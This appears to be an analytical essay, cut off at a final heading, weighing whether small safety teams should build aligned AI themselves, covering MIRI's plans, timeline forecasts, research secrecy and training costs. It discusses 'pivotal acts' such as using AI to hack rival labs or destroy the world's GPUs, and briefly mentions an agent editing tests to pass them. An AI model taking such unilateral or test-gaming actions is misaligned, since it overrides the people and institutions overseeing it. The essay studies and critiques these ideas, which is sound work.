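# Can small safety-focused teams build aligned AI when timelines are short, and what should they share?

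## The strategy and the situation it responds to

Direct construction is an AI safety strategy in which a group that fears the dangers of very powerful AI builds an aligned system itself, instead of only doing research for others to use. Its advocates usually expect such AI within a few years and doubt that the largest developers will make it safe. Many also argue that the group should be small and keep much of its work private. The idea goes back to at least 2001, when the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set out a design for what he called Friendly AI. A much-changed version survives in companies that now train some of the world's most capable models.

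Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. If a user asks a coding agent to get a program through its tests, an aligned agent fixes the program instead of editing the tests. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. A single system that could both draft a merger contract and plan a chemistry experiment to a professional standard would plausibly qualify. People with short timelines expect AGI within a few years. A student with this view might turn down a five-year doctorate because she expects AGI to arrive before she graduates. A team practises direct construction when it trains its own model and intends to use it. Publishing a method for catching deception in other companies' models does not count.

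The other two terms concern the effects of sharing research. A capability externality occurs when safety research speeds up progress in AI capabilities as a side effect. For example, if a safety team studying a network discovers why half of its training was wasted and publishes the finding, every developer who reads the paper can train a stronger model for the same money. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, such as a recipe for growing a dangerous virus. In this debate, the term mostly refers to ideas that would speed up the development of AGI.

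### Three plans under one name

People who talk about "building aligned AI" have meant quite different machines by it, and quite different teams.

Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was to be a "sovereign", a system that would work out what humanity would want on reflection and steer the long-run future accordingly. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, describes the institute's plan around 2013 as building such a system. Dai is not a neutral source, having argued against the plan since 2004, but he points to a line from the period that describes Yudkowsky as usually speaking of MIRI, or "a functional equivalent", as the builder. Others dispute how far this was the institute's plan. One commenter under Dai's post, who spent hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade,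 remembers the aims as technical progress on alignment, a public research field and saner decision-makers, but admits to knowing less about a confidential period of four or five years. Dai guesses that people at MIRI wanted different things and that Yudkowsky was the most eager to build.

Teams in this version of the strategy were meant to be small. MIRI (2017), for example, recalled in a fundraising appeal that its earlier goal had been to level off at 13 to 17 research staff and a budget of $3–4 million a year.

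By then MIRI's goal had changed. It now hoped to build a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities needed to end the period of acute risk. The system would carry out a limited set of concrete science and engineering tasks, enough for what MIRI's researchers call a pivotal act (an action that stops any later project from causing a catastrophe with AI). Humanity would then settle the long-run questions without a deadline. MIRI wanted to limit the system's capabilities because it expected alignment to be very hard and every additional capability to make it harder. Readers misunderstood "minimal" often enough that MIRI added a note explaining that it refers to the system's capabilities, not to the care taken in building it. The limited system also requires answers to fewer philosophical questions than a sovereign does, since nobody has to write down what a good future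 is, though Dai thinks it would still depend on unsettled questions in decision theory.

MIRI's 2017 plan left open how large a team would build the limited system. It allowed for anything from a small start-up to a multinational collaboration, and MIRI said that no existing project met its conditions. MIRI was small, with a budget of roughly $1.9 million in 2017 and hopes of hiring about ten more researchers over two years, mostly software engineers, but it described its own role as passing insights to the leading developers. The image of a dozen people building AGI in private, for which the strategy is known, fits the Friendly AI years better than the 2017 plan, whatever individual staff members hoped for.

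Some companies train frontier models, the most capable of their day, and give safety as the reason. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in 2024. Neither company set out to build a sovereign or a single-purpose device. Anthropic sells general-purpose models and is no longer small; it went public in November 2026, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Figures from its rival OpenAI give some idea of the scale at which such companies work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of usage used $23,000 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, a rate that would use up MIRI's entire 2017 budget in 83 days.

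Even in a frontier company, a small group of people decides what to train and when to release it. Dai's complaint that the Friendly AI plan would have put world-altering power into a few hands therefore also applies to Anthropic, although an argument about what a dozen researchers can engineer does not.

### Why sharing is part of the same question

A builder who wants to be careful needs a lead in time over the nearest rival, because care takes time and a rival who skips it will otherwise finish first. MIRI wanted its hypothetical project to have a lead large enough to spend "a substantial amount of time on safety measures". It also wanted research closure, meaning the ability to keep ideas and code within a trusted group. Closure helps protect the lead. If a team is six months ahead because of one training method and publishes it, its lead may soon shrink to the weeks others need to copy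 the method.

Keeping research secret doesn't guarantee the lead either. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. They write for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

Secrecy also means that some errors go uncaught. Dai points out that cryptographers publish their security proofs for a whole profession to attack, and still find years later that a "provably secure" scheme rested on a false assumption. A closed team would be working in a hurry on a harder and newer problem, without that scrutiny. A commenter who took MIRI's side replied that a larger and more democratic project would overlook the same hidden problems, and that one which waited for global consensus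 would lose to someone who didn't wait. This is a fair answer to the charge that small teams are uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't show that a small team would be right when it declared its system safe.

Anthropic provided an example in November 2026. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up AI development. The opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason if one accepts the case for research closure, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word, and METR has access only with the company's permission.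 Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the redactions irresponsible, given that OpenAI has published detailed figures of its own. Outsiders can't tell whether the cuts protect the world or the company's market position, because Anthropic could give the same explanation in either case.

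### Timelines at the end of 2026

The best-known measurement of AI progress is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes some fixed share of the time, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a human expert would need (Planned Obsolescence, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026). In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its suite had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is an update that adds much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information. If that pace held for a year, the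 length would grow from one working week to about ten.

The models also did badly when METR tested them on work without a checkable answer. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports these results, summarising MIT Technology Review. They matter more to a safety team than to most users because a large part of the team's job is deciding what to test for and whether an argument for safety holds up.

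Records from inside the companies suggest that agents are less capable than the benchmark implies. OpenAI estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam estimates how long a task agents can complete with 80% reliability, and finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates derived from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster, but a factor of ten is too small to explain the whole gap. Naam has a good case that benchmark horizons overstate what an agent can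 do unsupervised in a real laboratory. His figures are weaker evidence that progress is slow, since OpenAI's estimates show success on the longer tasks more than doubling in seven months.

The finding that most influenced forecasters was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and says METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR called the estimate very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and the baseline years may have been unusually slow. Mother Jones reports, however, that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar metric. Naam cites the economists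 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, but METR says it is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The evidence needed to judge between these views may well be in the redacted part.

Even so, forecasts shortened sharply. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), barely changed. In November, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate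 all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. They name the METR report as their largest influence, so their forecast relies on a partly redacted report. Their most aggressive model had given an acceleration of that size by November less than a 4% chance, which is a reason both to revise the dates and to trust the model less.

Mowshowitz, who is himself alarmed, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, but that he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Mother Jones found that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Sceptics in the same article doubt that the money and computing power behind recent gains will keep growing, or that better AI researchers would be enough to set off a runaway process.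 If the 2027 forecasts are right, a new team has less time than MIRI gave itself in 2017 to hire ten people.

A small team would also start far behind the leading companies. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were level in mid-November on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and Anthropic was slightly ahead on another index. Google had just released a model called Neon. By early December, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, though he still did most of his own work with the older Claude Opus 5.5. Public rankings also understate the gap, because the companies have unreleased models stronger than anything they sell and use them to build the next ones, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford notes in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

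## Why short timelines are said to favour building

Some people argue that a small team should try to build its own AI when little time is left, even though starting years behind would seem to make its case weakest then. They start from a good future and work out what would have to happen just before it, then just before that, until they reach something people can do now. MIRI published a full version of this argument in 2017, in eight steps.

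### The chain from a good future to a safe design

MIRI's argument began with the long-run goal that humanity should work out what the best possible future is and bring it about. Nobody yet knows what that future looks like, and MIRI thought that anyone who rushed to lock in one version would make catastrophic mistakes. It concluded that people need a stable period in which to improve their judgment and, among other things, solve alignment for fully autonomous systems. This part of the argument assumes that mistakes about the future can become permanent and that people would use the stable period to think well.

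MIRI argued that a stable period can't begin while AGI may kill everyone within a few decades, so someone must first end the acute risk. A reader who puts that risk at 1% per century can reject the argument at this step. MIRI also said that ending the risk would take a new technology, which would leave treaties and regulation with a supporting role at best. In a footnote, it granted that other, less likely paths deserve some of the world's effort, but it didn't name them.

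MIRI expected the technology to come from AGI because it thought AGI would arrive before any other invention that could serve the same purpose. It also expected that a project could safely automate a small set of science and engineering tasks "if early AGI systems can be used safely at all", though meeting that condition would mean solving most of the alignment problem.

The system meant to carry out these tasks is the minimal aligned AGI. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, explains that keeping this system weak isn't enough to make it safe, because a good design should also fail safely if the system turns out much smarter than intended. A commenter asked whether a team with one unsolved problem could run its system at a small scale, where the problem wouldn't appear. The reply was that a team that had to rely on this would be in a really bad state.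 A system asked to design a cheaper chip shouldn't be looking for ways to deceive its operators at all, even if it lacks the hardware to succeed.

Another commenter doubted that "minimal" makes sense here. The commenter argued that there is no minimal arithmetician, because a machine that can do arithmetic at all can do it perfectly, and that intelligence might likewise rest on one simple algorithm. Current models are some evidence against this. In METR's November tests, they finished programming tasks that take a person a week but failed to design a single useful evaluation, so a model can have at least some capabilities without others.

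MIRI thought success would require a project with a technological edge, good security, the ability to keep its research private and several other qualities. Its developers would also have to understand their system well enough to say what problem each part was solving, much as developers of secure software can explain why it has no unforeseen holes. To achieve this, researchers would have to steer from the start towards designs that are easy to understand. MIRI expected most other designs to take years of extra work to align afterwards.

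The requirement for understandable designs is hard to meet today, because companies make their strongest models by training very large neural networks, and nobody can explain how those networks work to anything like MIRI's standard. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this complaint themselves in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A team that wanted to follow the 2017 chain today would have to overtake the leading companies with a different kind of AI, or give up the understanding that was supposed to make its own AI safe.

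### Whose plan was it?

At least two readers took the chain to be MIRI's own plan. Bensinger corrected them in a note, explaining that it described what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world" if things turned out well. MIRI itself worked on the last link, the choice of designs, and was "not trying to develop AGI".

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, later published an account that suggested something more ambitious. She recalled Soares, then MIRI's executive director, often saying that "we" must create a human emulation (a software copy of a human mind) with nanotechnology designed by a "genie" AI. Soares replied that "we" had meant humanity. He said that emulation was his best concrete idea at the time for what a limited AGI could do, and that he had no great confidence in it. He wanted every team working towards AGI to have a specific idea of this kind. Taylor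 answered that she hadn't meant to imply that the plan was fixed, or that the small group carrying it out had to be MIRI.

The 2025 thread under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* contains better evidence for the early years. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky describes his job as working out how to build a friendly AI and then building one. "Someone has to do it," he says. "'Someone' is us." A commenter thought, without much confidence, that the switch from a sovereign to a limited system happened around 2016. Taylor remembered discussions inside MIRI about melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, she was told it had to be something much bigger. But she also found it unclear how much power MIRI thought it had to do any of this itself.

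Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and had spent years around MIRI's researchers, objected to calling any of this a plan by MIRI to take over the world. He considers such a plan very different from published advice for whoever is about to build extremely powerful AI anyway. He allows that MIRI may have tried to build an aligned system during its confidential years. On this evidence, Yudkowsky intended to build AI in the early period, and the 2017 chain was mostly advice to others.

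Even if every step in the chain is right, it shows only that some careful project should be in front, which is a weaker conclusion than people often draw. Whether a new small team should try to become that project is a separate question, and the deadline affects the answer.

### The time budget

Suppose that researchers outside the leading companies need 15 months to develop a safety method, and a company then needs another 12 months to understand it, test it on large models and build it into a training run. This delay hardly matters if AGI is ten years away, but if AGI is 24 months away, the method is ready three months too late. A team that builds its own system avoids the handover and has nine months left. It also doesn't have to persuade people with other priorities to use the method. And if MIRI was right that most designs are very hard to align afterwards, a company that has already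 chosen such a design may be unable to use the method even if it is ready in time.

But the builder also has to catch up with the leaders. Let R be the months needed for the research, H the months for the handover and C the months for catching up. If the same few people must do both jobs in either case, building takes R + C months and assisting takes R + H. The builder finishes sooner only if C is smaller than H, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. A short deadline leaves too little time for catching up as well as for the handover. In the example, the new team would have to catch up with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI within nine months.

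A team that is g months behind and moves r times as fast as the leader needs g/(r − 1) months to catch up. A newcomer 18 months behind would need 36 months at one and a half times the leader's speed, and 18 months at twice its speed. If the leader then doubles its pace, which is roughly what METR estimates has happened at Anthropic, the newcomer that was twice as fast only matches it and the gap stops shrinking. A newcomer can rent the leader's public models to speed up its work, but the leader has better ones in-house.

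Some advocates of building think this arithmetic doesn't apply, because they don't think the leaders have the right approach. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, defended MIRI's old plan in the 2025 thread, in a comment he described as 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocate. He believes that superintelligence needs ideas more than computing power. MIRI also left open in 2017 how much capital early AGI would need. If Byrnes is right, a dozen people with the right idea could overtake a company that spends billions, and it may take them very little time. But they could lose their lead just as quickly, since anyone who learned the idea could use it too.

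### A comparison with illustrative numbers

The chance that building succeeds is the product of three probabilities: that the team reaches the frontier, that its system is aligned if it does, and that the team then uses the system well. Assisting succeeds if the team produces a result good enough to make the difference between a safe and an unsafe system at a leading company, and that company adopts it in time. The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the probabilities combine.

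| Case | Building: reach × aligned × used well | Assisting: useful × adopted |
|---|---|---|
| New team, AGI in ten years | 5% × 30% × 70% = 1.05% | 10% × 50% = 5% |
| New team, AGI in two years | 1% × 20% × 70% = 0.14% | 5% × 20% = 1% |
| New team, AGI in two years, ideas matter more than computing power | 20% × 20% × 70% = 2.8% | 5% × 20% = 1% |
| Company already at the frontier, AGI in two years | 60% × 20% × 70% = 8.4% | 5% × 20% = 1% |

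Shortening the deadline from ten years to two hurts both strategies, but with these numbers it hurts building more. The chance of reaching the frontier falls to a fifth of what it was, while the chance of adoption falls to two-fifths. For building to win in the ordinary two-year case, the new team would need about a 7% chance of reaching the frontier, or the chance that companies adopt outside work in time would have to be below 3%. Someone who has watched companies ignore safety research for years might believe the chance of adoption is that low, and this seems to me the best support for the time-budget argument.

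The case for an outside team building depends mainly on its chance of reaching the frontier, which reasonable people could put anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. No other factor in the case varies as much. For a company already at the frontier, the case depends on whether it can align what it builds. Yudkowsky and Soares now put the chance of that close to zero for everyone. They argue that with present methods the builder's good intentions don't carry over into the AI, so it makes no difference who builds it first.

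The table leaves out what happens when building fails. In the ordinary two-year case, the new team has a 0.8% chance of reaching the frontier with a misaligned system, nearly six times its chance of success. The same chance is 48% for the company at the frontier. A team that notices the problem can refuse to switch the system on. If it doesn't notice, the harm it adds depends on what would have happened otherwise. That harm is small to someone convinced that a rival would have released an equally dangerous system a month later, but anyone who thinks the world might have stopped in time will count the loss as nearly everything and won't find building justified under any plausible numbers in the table.

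### Pivotal acts and their critics

The 70% for "used well" was generous. On MIRI's account, using the system well means performing a pivotal act, a term that is deliberately defined narrowly. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the reference site Arbital's reason for the narrow definition, which is that people who learn that an event matters less than they thought are tempted to keep calling it relevant by pointing to some far-fetched chain of effects. For example, a machine that could tell which mathematical statements are provable would help mathematics, but it would be one contribution among many to a good future and wouldn't stop the next project from building a dangerous AI.

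The researcher Andrew Critch argued against this approach in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first group with safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force, for example by hacking their computers or sending tiny robots to destroy their chips. His main objection is that the intention does damage years before anyone can act on it. Other institutions won't trust a team that plans to sabotage them. Rivals hear of the plan through departing staff, grow afraid and race harder. Inside the team, recruits who doubt the plan start to look like potential traitors. If the team ever gets its powerful system, it will feel pressure to act before others can stop it or defend themselves. In the table's terms, a plan meant to secure the third factor lowers the first two.

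Critch also thinks the argument for such acts contains a plain mistake. One safe project doesn't stop the others from building something unsafe, but that doesn't mean the safe project has to stop them by itself. Well before AGI, a company could show alarming capabilities to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate everyone. Critch accepts that humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to prepare them.

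John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Despite many frightening demonstrations and many proposals for regulation, there is still no worldwide ban. AI should be harder to stop, he argued, because its worst dangers are harder to see than a plague and because there is so much money in it. He also said a unilateral act was a far easier problem than getting the major governments to act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act apart from the intentions that lead up to it. Wentworth still held that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of succeeding at one by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after accounting for other people's reactions. He is right that a list of drawbacks doesn't settle which plan is better, but his figure is an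 intuition, and to support it he would need to estimate the plan's effect on rivals.

Dai's more practical objection, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, is that if an AI burned all the GPUs, everyone would start building new ones the next day and the race would resume. A commenter under Critch's post had already made this point, and added that every government would treat the team as an enemy, so the team would need an AI able to defeat all those governments' armed forces, and would then probably have to govern. One defender conceded that melting the GPUs wouldn't count as pivotal without some way to prevent new ones. He offered propaganda and durable nanomachines that keep destroying GPUs only as examples of what might be possible. If the act that ends the risk requires an AI that can outfight or outmanoeuvre every state, the minimal aligned AGI would no longer have minimal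 capabilities, and would lose most of the hoped-for advantage of being easier to align.

Yudkowsky described part of the difficulty in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017. The first limited AGI, he wrote, can't defend itself against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to watch every other project closely and would hold a veto over all later uses of such power. He feared that the wrong people in that position could permanently ruin the future, for example by deciding that emulated humans aren't people and have no rights. Scott Alexander is less worried in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argues that dictators put people in camps because they fear revolt, and nobody can revolt against someone who controls an aligned superintelligence. His argument offers some reassurance about cruelty motivated by fear,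 but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's concern about a ruler who sincerely holds bad values.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes changing humanity's course through many acts by many institutions. One example is an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with a network of devices that send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware running a rogue AI. Commenting on the post, Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are. His reply is a good one because Critch's version also needs force somewhere, but it matters whether states use that force under some agreed rule or a private laboratory uses it by surprise.

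### The alternatives

Byrnes pointed out that listing a plan's faults doesn't refute the case for it if its supporters already agree that it is terrible but think every other plan is worse. The critic has to name an alternative and compare the two.

The nearest alternative is to join a leading company, which removes much of the handover without requiring anybody to catch up. If working inside raised the chance of adoption in the two-year case from 20% to 60%, the chance of success would be 3%, about twenty times that of the new team that builds. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing group Apollo Research, starts from the leading companies and sets two minimum goals: the companies must keep their models from being stolen, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be secretly working against them. Even Yudkowsky's 2017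 document considers this route, suggesting that it might be possible to save the world if DeepMind, now part of Google, set up a closed and secure group with the right attitude to alignment and leaders it could trust. But a safety researcher who joins such a company gives up control over what it releases, and may improve its products without making them safer.

A pause that extended the deadline from two years to ten would raise the figures in the table from 1% to 5% for assisting and from 0.14% to about 1% for building. *Enough about AI timelines* recommends campaigning for a pause because it makes sense whether AGI is near or far, and complains about people who change strategy with every new model. One reader partly agreed, but thought the real mistake was to plan around a single median year instead of a range of dates. The usual objections, which AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing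 down AI* takes from Alexander, are that a campaign would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, leaving reckless developers to reach AGI first. Yudkowsky and Soares now think that stopping is possible and "might not even be all that hard". Byrnes understands Yudkowsky to expect a pause to last a decade or two at most, after which the world would still need another plan.

Dai preferred enhancing human intelligence. He proposed using embryo selection or cloning to produce many more people of exceptional ability, and delaying AI until they were old enough to work on it. A child born in 2027 will turn 18 in 2045, so under short timelines this is useless without a very long pause. Byrnes's more fundamental objection is that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and he sees no reason why more of them would behave differently. Yudkowsky mildly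 rejected the idea early on, writing that he might switch jobs if someone found a safe and powerful enough method. Habryka thinks, in hindsight, that enhancement was a much better bet than building.

People who expect all of these to fail are left with the argument that one commenter put to Dai: nobody should build AGI, but if someone is going to anyway, it may be right to build it first, provided the builder can really align it. Dai declined to endorse even that. He replied that people tend to think of themselves as careful and of others as reckless, so too many teams would conclude that the exception applied to them.

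## What a team would need

A new team's chance of reaching the frontier depends on its money, chips, people and ideas. In 2017, an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good project would look like. He replied with six requirements, which MIRI published in 2022. Several of them went beyond these resources, and he thought one of those was harder to get than money. He described several levels of each requirement, starting with "token", but said he mostly sorts projects into adequate and inadequate.

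### Yudkowsky's six requirements

Trustworthy command is about who controls the system, in law and in practice. Yudkowsky called it adequate if everyone in charge, including every board member, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board would also have to accept that the technical leaders keep a way to wipe the disks in case the board suddenly decides to release the AI to the public.

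Research closure is adequate when everyone on the project agrees with it and staff learn only what their own work requires. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a laboratory where researchers may keep a discovery private but face social pressure not to, because some colleague always objects that another group will publish the same idea in six months.

Yudkowsky's standard for operational security is that a major government can't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. The system would run in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks, and staff would go through something like the vetting for a government security clearance. He was this strict because he expected at least a year in which the project couldn't yet trust its AGI with a pivotal act, but a thief could strip out the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. He thought even a leak of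 the main ideas would let others build an unalignable AGI with a tenth of the labour.

The fourth requirement is a commitment to the common good. The long-run goal of leaders and staff would be something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. In the short run, they would put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of their own ideas for improving it. He thought this requirement was easier to meet than the others, but that publishing a mission statement would not meet it.

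Adequate resources would give the project a two-year lead over everyone else, with no obvious way for rivals to catch up. In the summary at the top of the same document, the required lead is only one year or more.

Yudkowsky called the remaining requirement, alignment mindset, "the real killer". A project has it when its members see building AGI as mostly a matter of aligning it, write down the assumptions the system's safety depends on, and keep checking whether they hold. The project also needs a technical lead who can invent new safety measures and has enough authority to get them adopted. People who lack this way of thinking can't recognise it in others. A founder who is careful in the ordinary way can't tell a candidate who sees deeper dangers from one who only talks gravely about risk, and so will probably hire the wrong person and not find out. Yudkowsky also didn't think a written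 plan could replace such a person, because some of its main ideas would turn out to be wrong and someone would have to notice before the system failed.

People have trouble judging a skill they lack, so outsiders can't check whether a project meets the requirement. Yudkowsky wrote that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares, and the only other person he considered for technical command was the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. But by the time MIRI published the document in 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had a technical plan for such a project. A MIRI staff member explained in the comments that both regarded their own past alignment research as a failure and knew of no new direction promising enough to concentrate on.

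A small group also can't easily get what it lacks by merging with another organisation. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a project with strict secrecy merges with a looser one, the result is a closed group inside an open organisation, which he considered inadequate. The same applies to vetting and the other requirements. A careful team that joins a rich company to get its chips also gets the company's board and its unvetted staff.

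### What the frontier costs

In 2017, Yudkowsky saw DeepMind as the obvious candidate for a project with adequate resources. Keeping up has become far more expensive since. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost roughly half a billion dollars. That year, xAI had about 200,000 GPUs in its Colossus cluster in Memphis, and companies have built larger sites since. Meta spent about $72 billion on capital investment in 2025, most of it on data centres and servers.

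Investors have also become willing to give new laboratories far more than MIRI's $1.9 million budget. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports a first funding round worth about $28 million for each of the company's 43 people. EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) reports that Mirendil, which makes AI research tools for scientists, raised that sum in November. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that The Economist counted 29 such "neolabs" founded over two years, with $23 billion between them. Safe Superintelligence Inc. is one of the richest, with a reported $8 billion. Fewer than 35% of the 29 had released a commercial product, so investors are apparently willing to wait for revenue, as a safety-focused team would need them to.

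Still, all 29 together have raised less than a third of what Meta spent in one year. Discovery Loop could pay for two training runs the size of Grok 4's, but would then have little left for salaries and experiments. Few safety groups could match its founders. One of them, Dean, joined Google in 1999 and co-founded its Brain research team. A dozen capable but unknown researchers probably wouldn't get the same terms.

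### DeepSeek and the $6 million model

People who think a small team can compete often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model based on it, R1, a month later. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company says it trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. In a *Nature* article in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

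These figures are plausible. V3 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4 used about 150 times as many operations, on Epoch's estimate, and cost nearly 100 times as much.

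But these costs cover only the final runs. The V3 report's figure excludes earlier research and test runs of designs and data. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs over its history, at least 85 times the cost of the two runs together. Some of those chips served other purposes, including the trading business of the hedge fund behind the company, so V3 doesn't account for the whole difference. The larger figure is still closer to what a newcomer would need, because a newcomer doesn't know in advance which run will work. The V3 report also lists about 200 contributors.

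DeepSeek also trailed the leaders. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in prices. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. Even on a more generous view, DeepSeek showed that a few hundred people with hundreds of millions of dollars could get within a year of the leaders in early 2025, but not that a dozen people with $6 million could, or that anyone could take a two-year lead this way.

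### If AGI mainly needs ideas

All of this assumes that AGI will come from larger versions of what companies train today, and Byrnes thinks it won't. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, he argues from the human cortex, which he regards as about 100 million repeating units running more or less the same learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain fits in a small genome, yet people can farm, fly rockets and run companies without anyone redesigning their brains for each job. Byrnes expects someone to find a similar algorithm eventually, and guesses that one gaming GPU would then be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take another 0 to 30 person-years of work, which a team of twelve could finish within two and a half years. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years.

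But those 30 person-years start only after a discovery that researchers have failed to make in decades of trying. Byrnes points out that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time even when a lot of money is at stake. He gives the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that is still unsolved despite a long-standing $1 million prize, and notes that difficult proofs often look simple once someone has found them. His point, however, gives a particular team no reason to expect to make the discovery.

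Byrnes's view also fits badly with short timelines. He put AGI "probably" 5 to 25 years away because he doesn't expect today's language models to reach it. A team that bases its hope of competing on his theory can't also base its urgency on forecasts that assume he is wrong, unless it explains why the new algorithm should turn up in the next two years. He also expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train such a system.

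The evidence since then is mixed. In early 2026, Byrnes told Liron, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, that he no longer says language models will "plateau", because they keep improving in some respects. He supposed that their recent abilities would have surprised him earlier. He still thinks they struggle more the further a task is from their training data. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR fits his view, but they may just be slower to learn this skill than programming.

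### How far efficiency gains can replace chips

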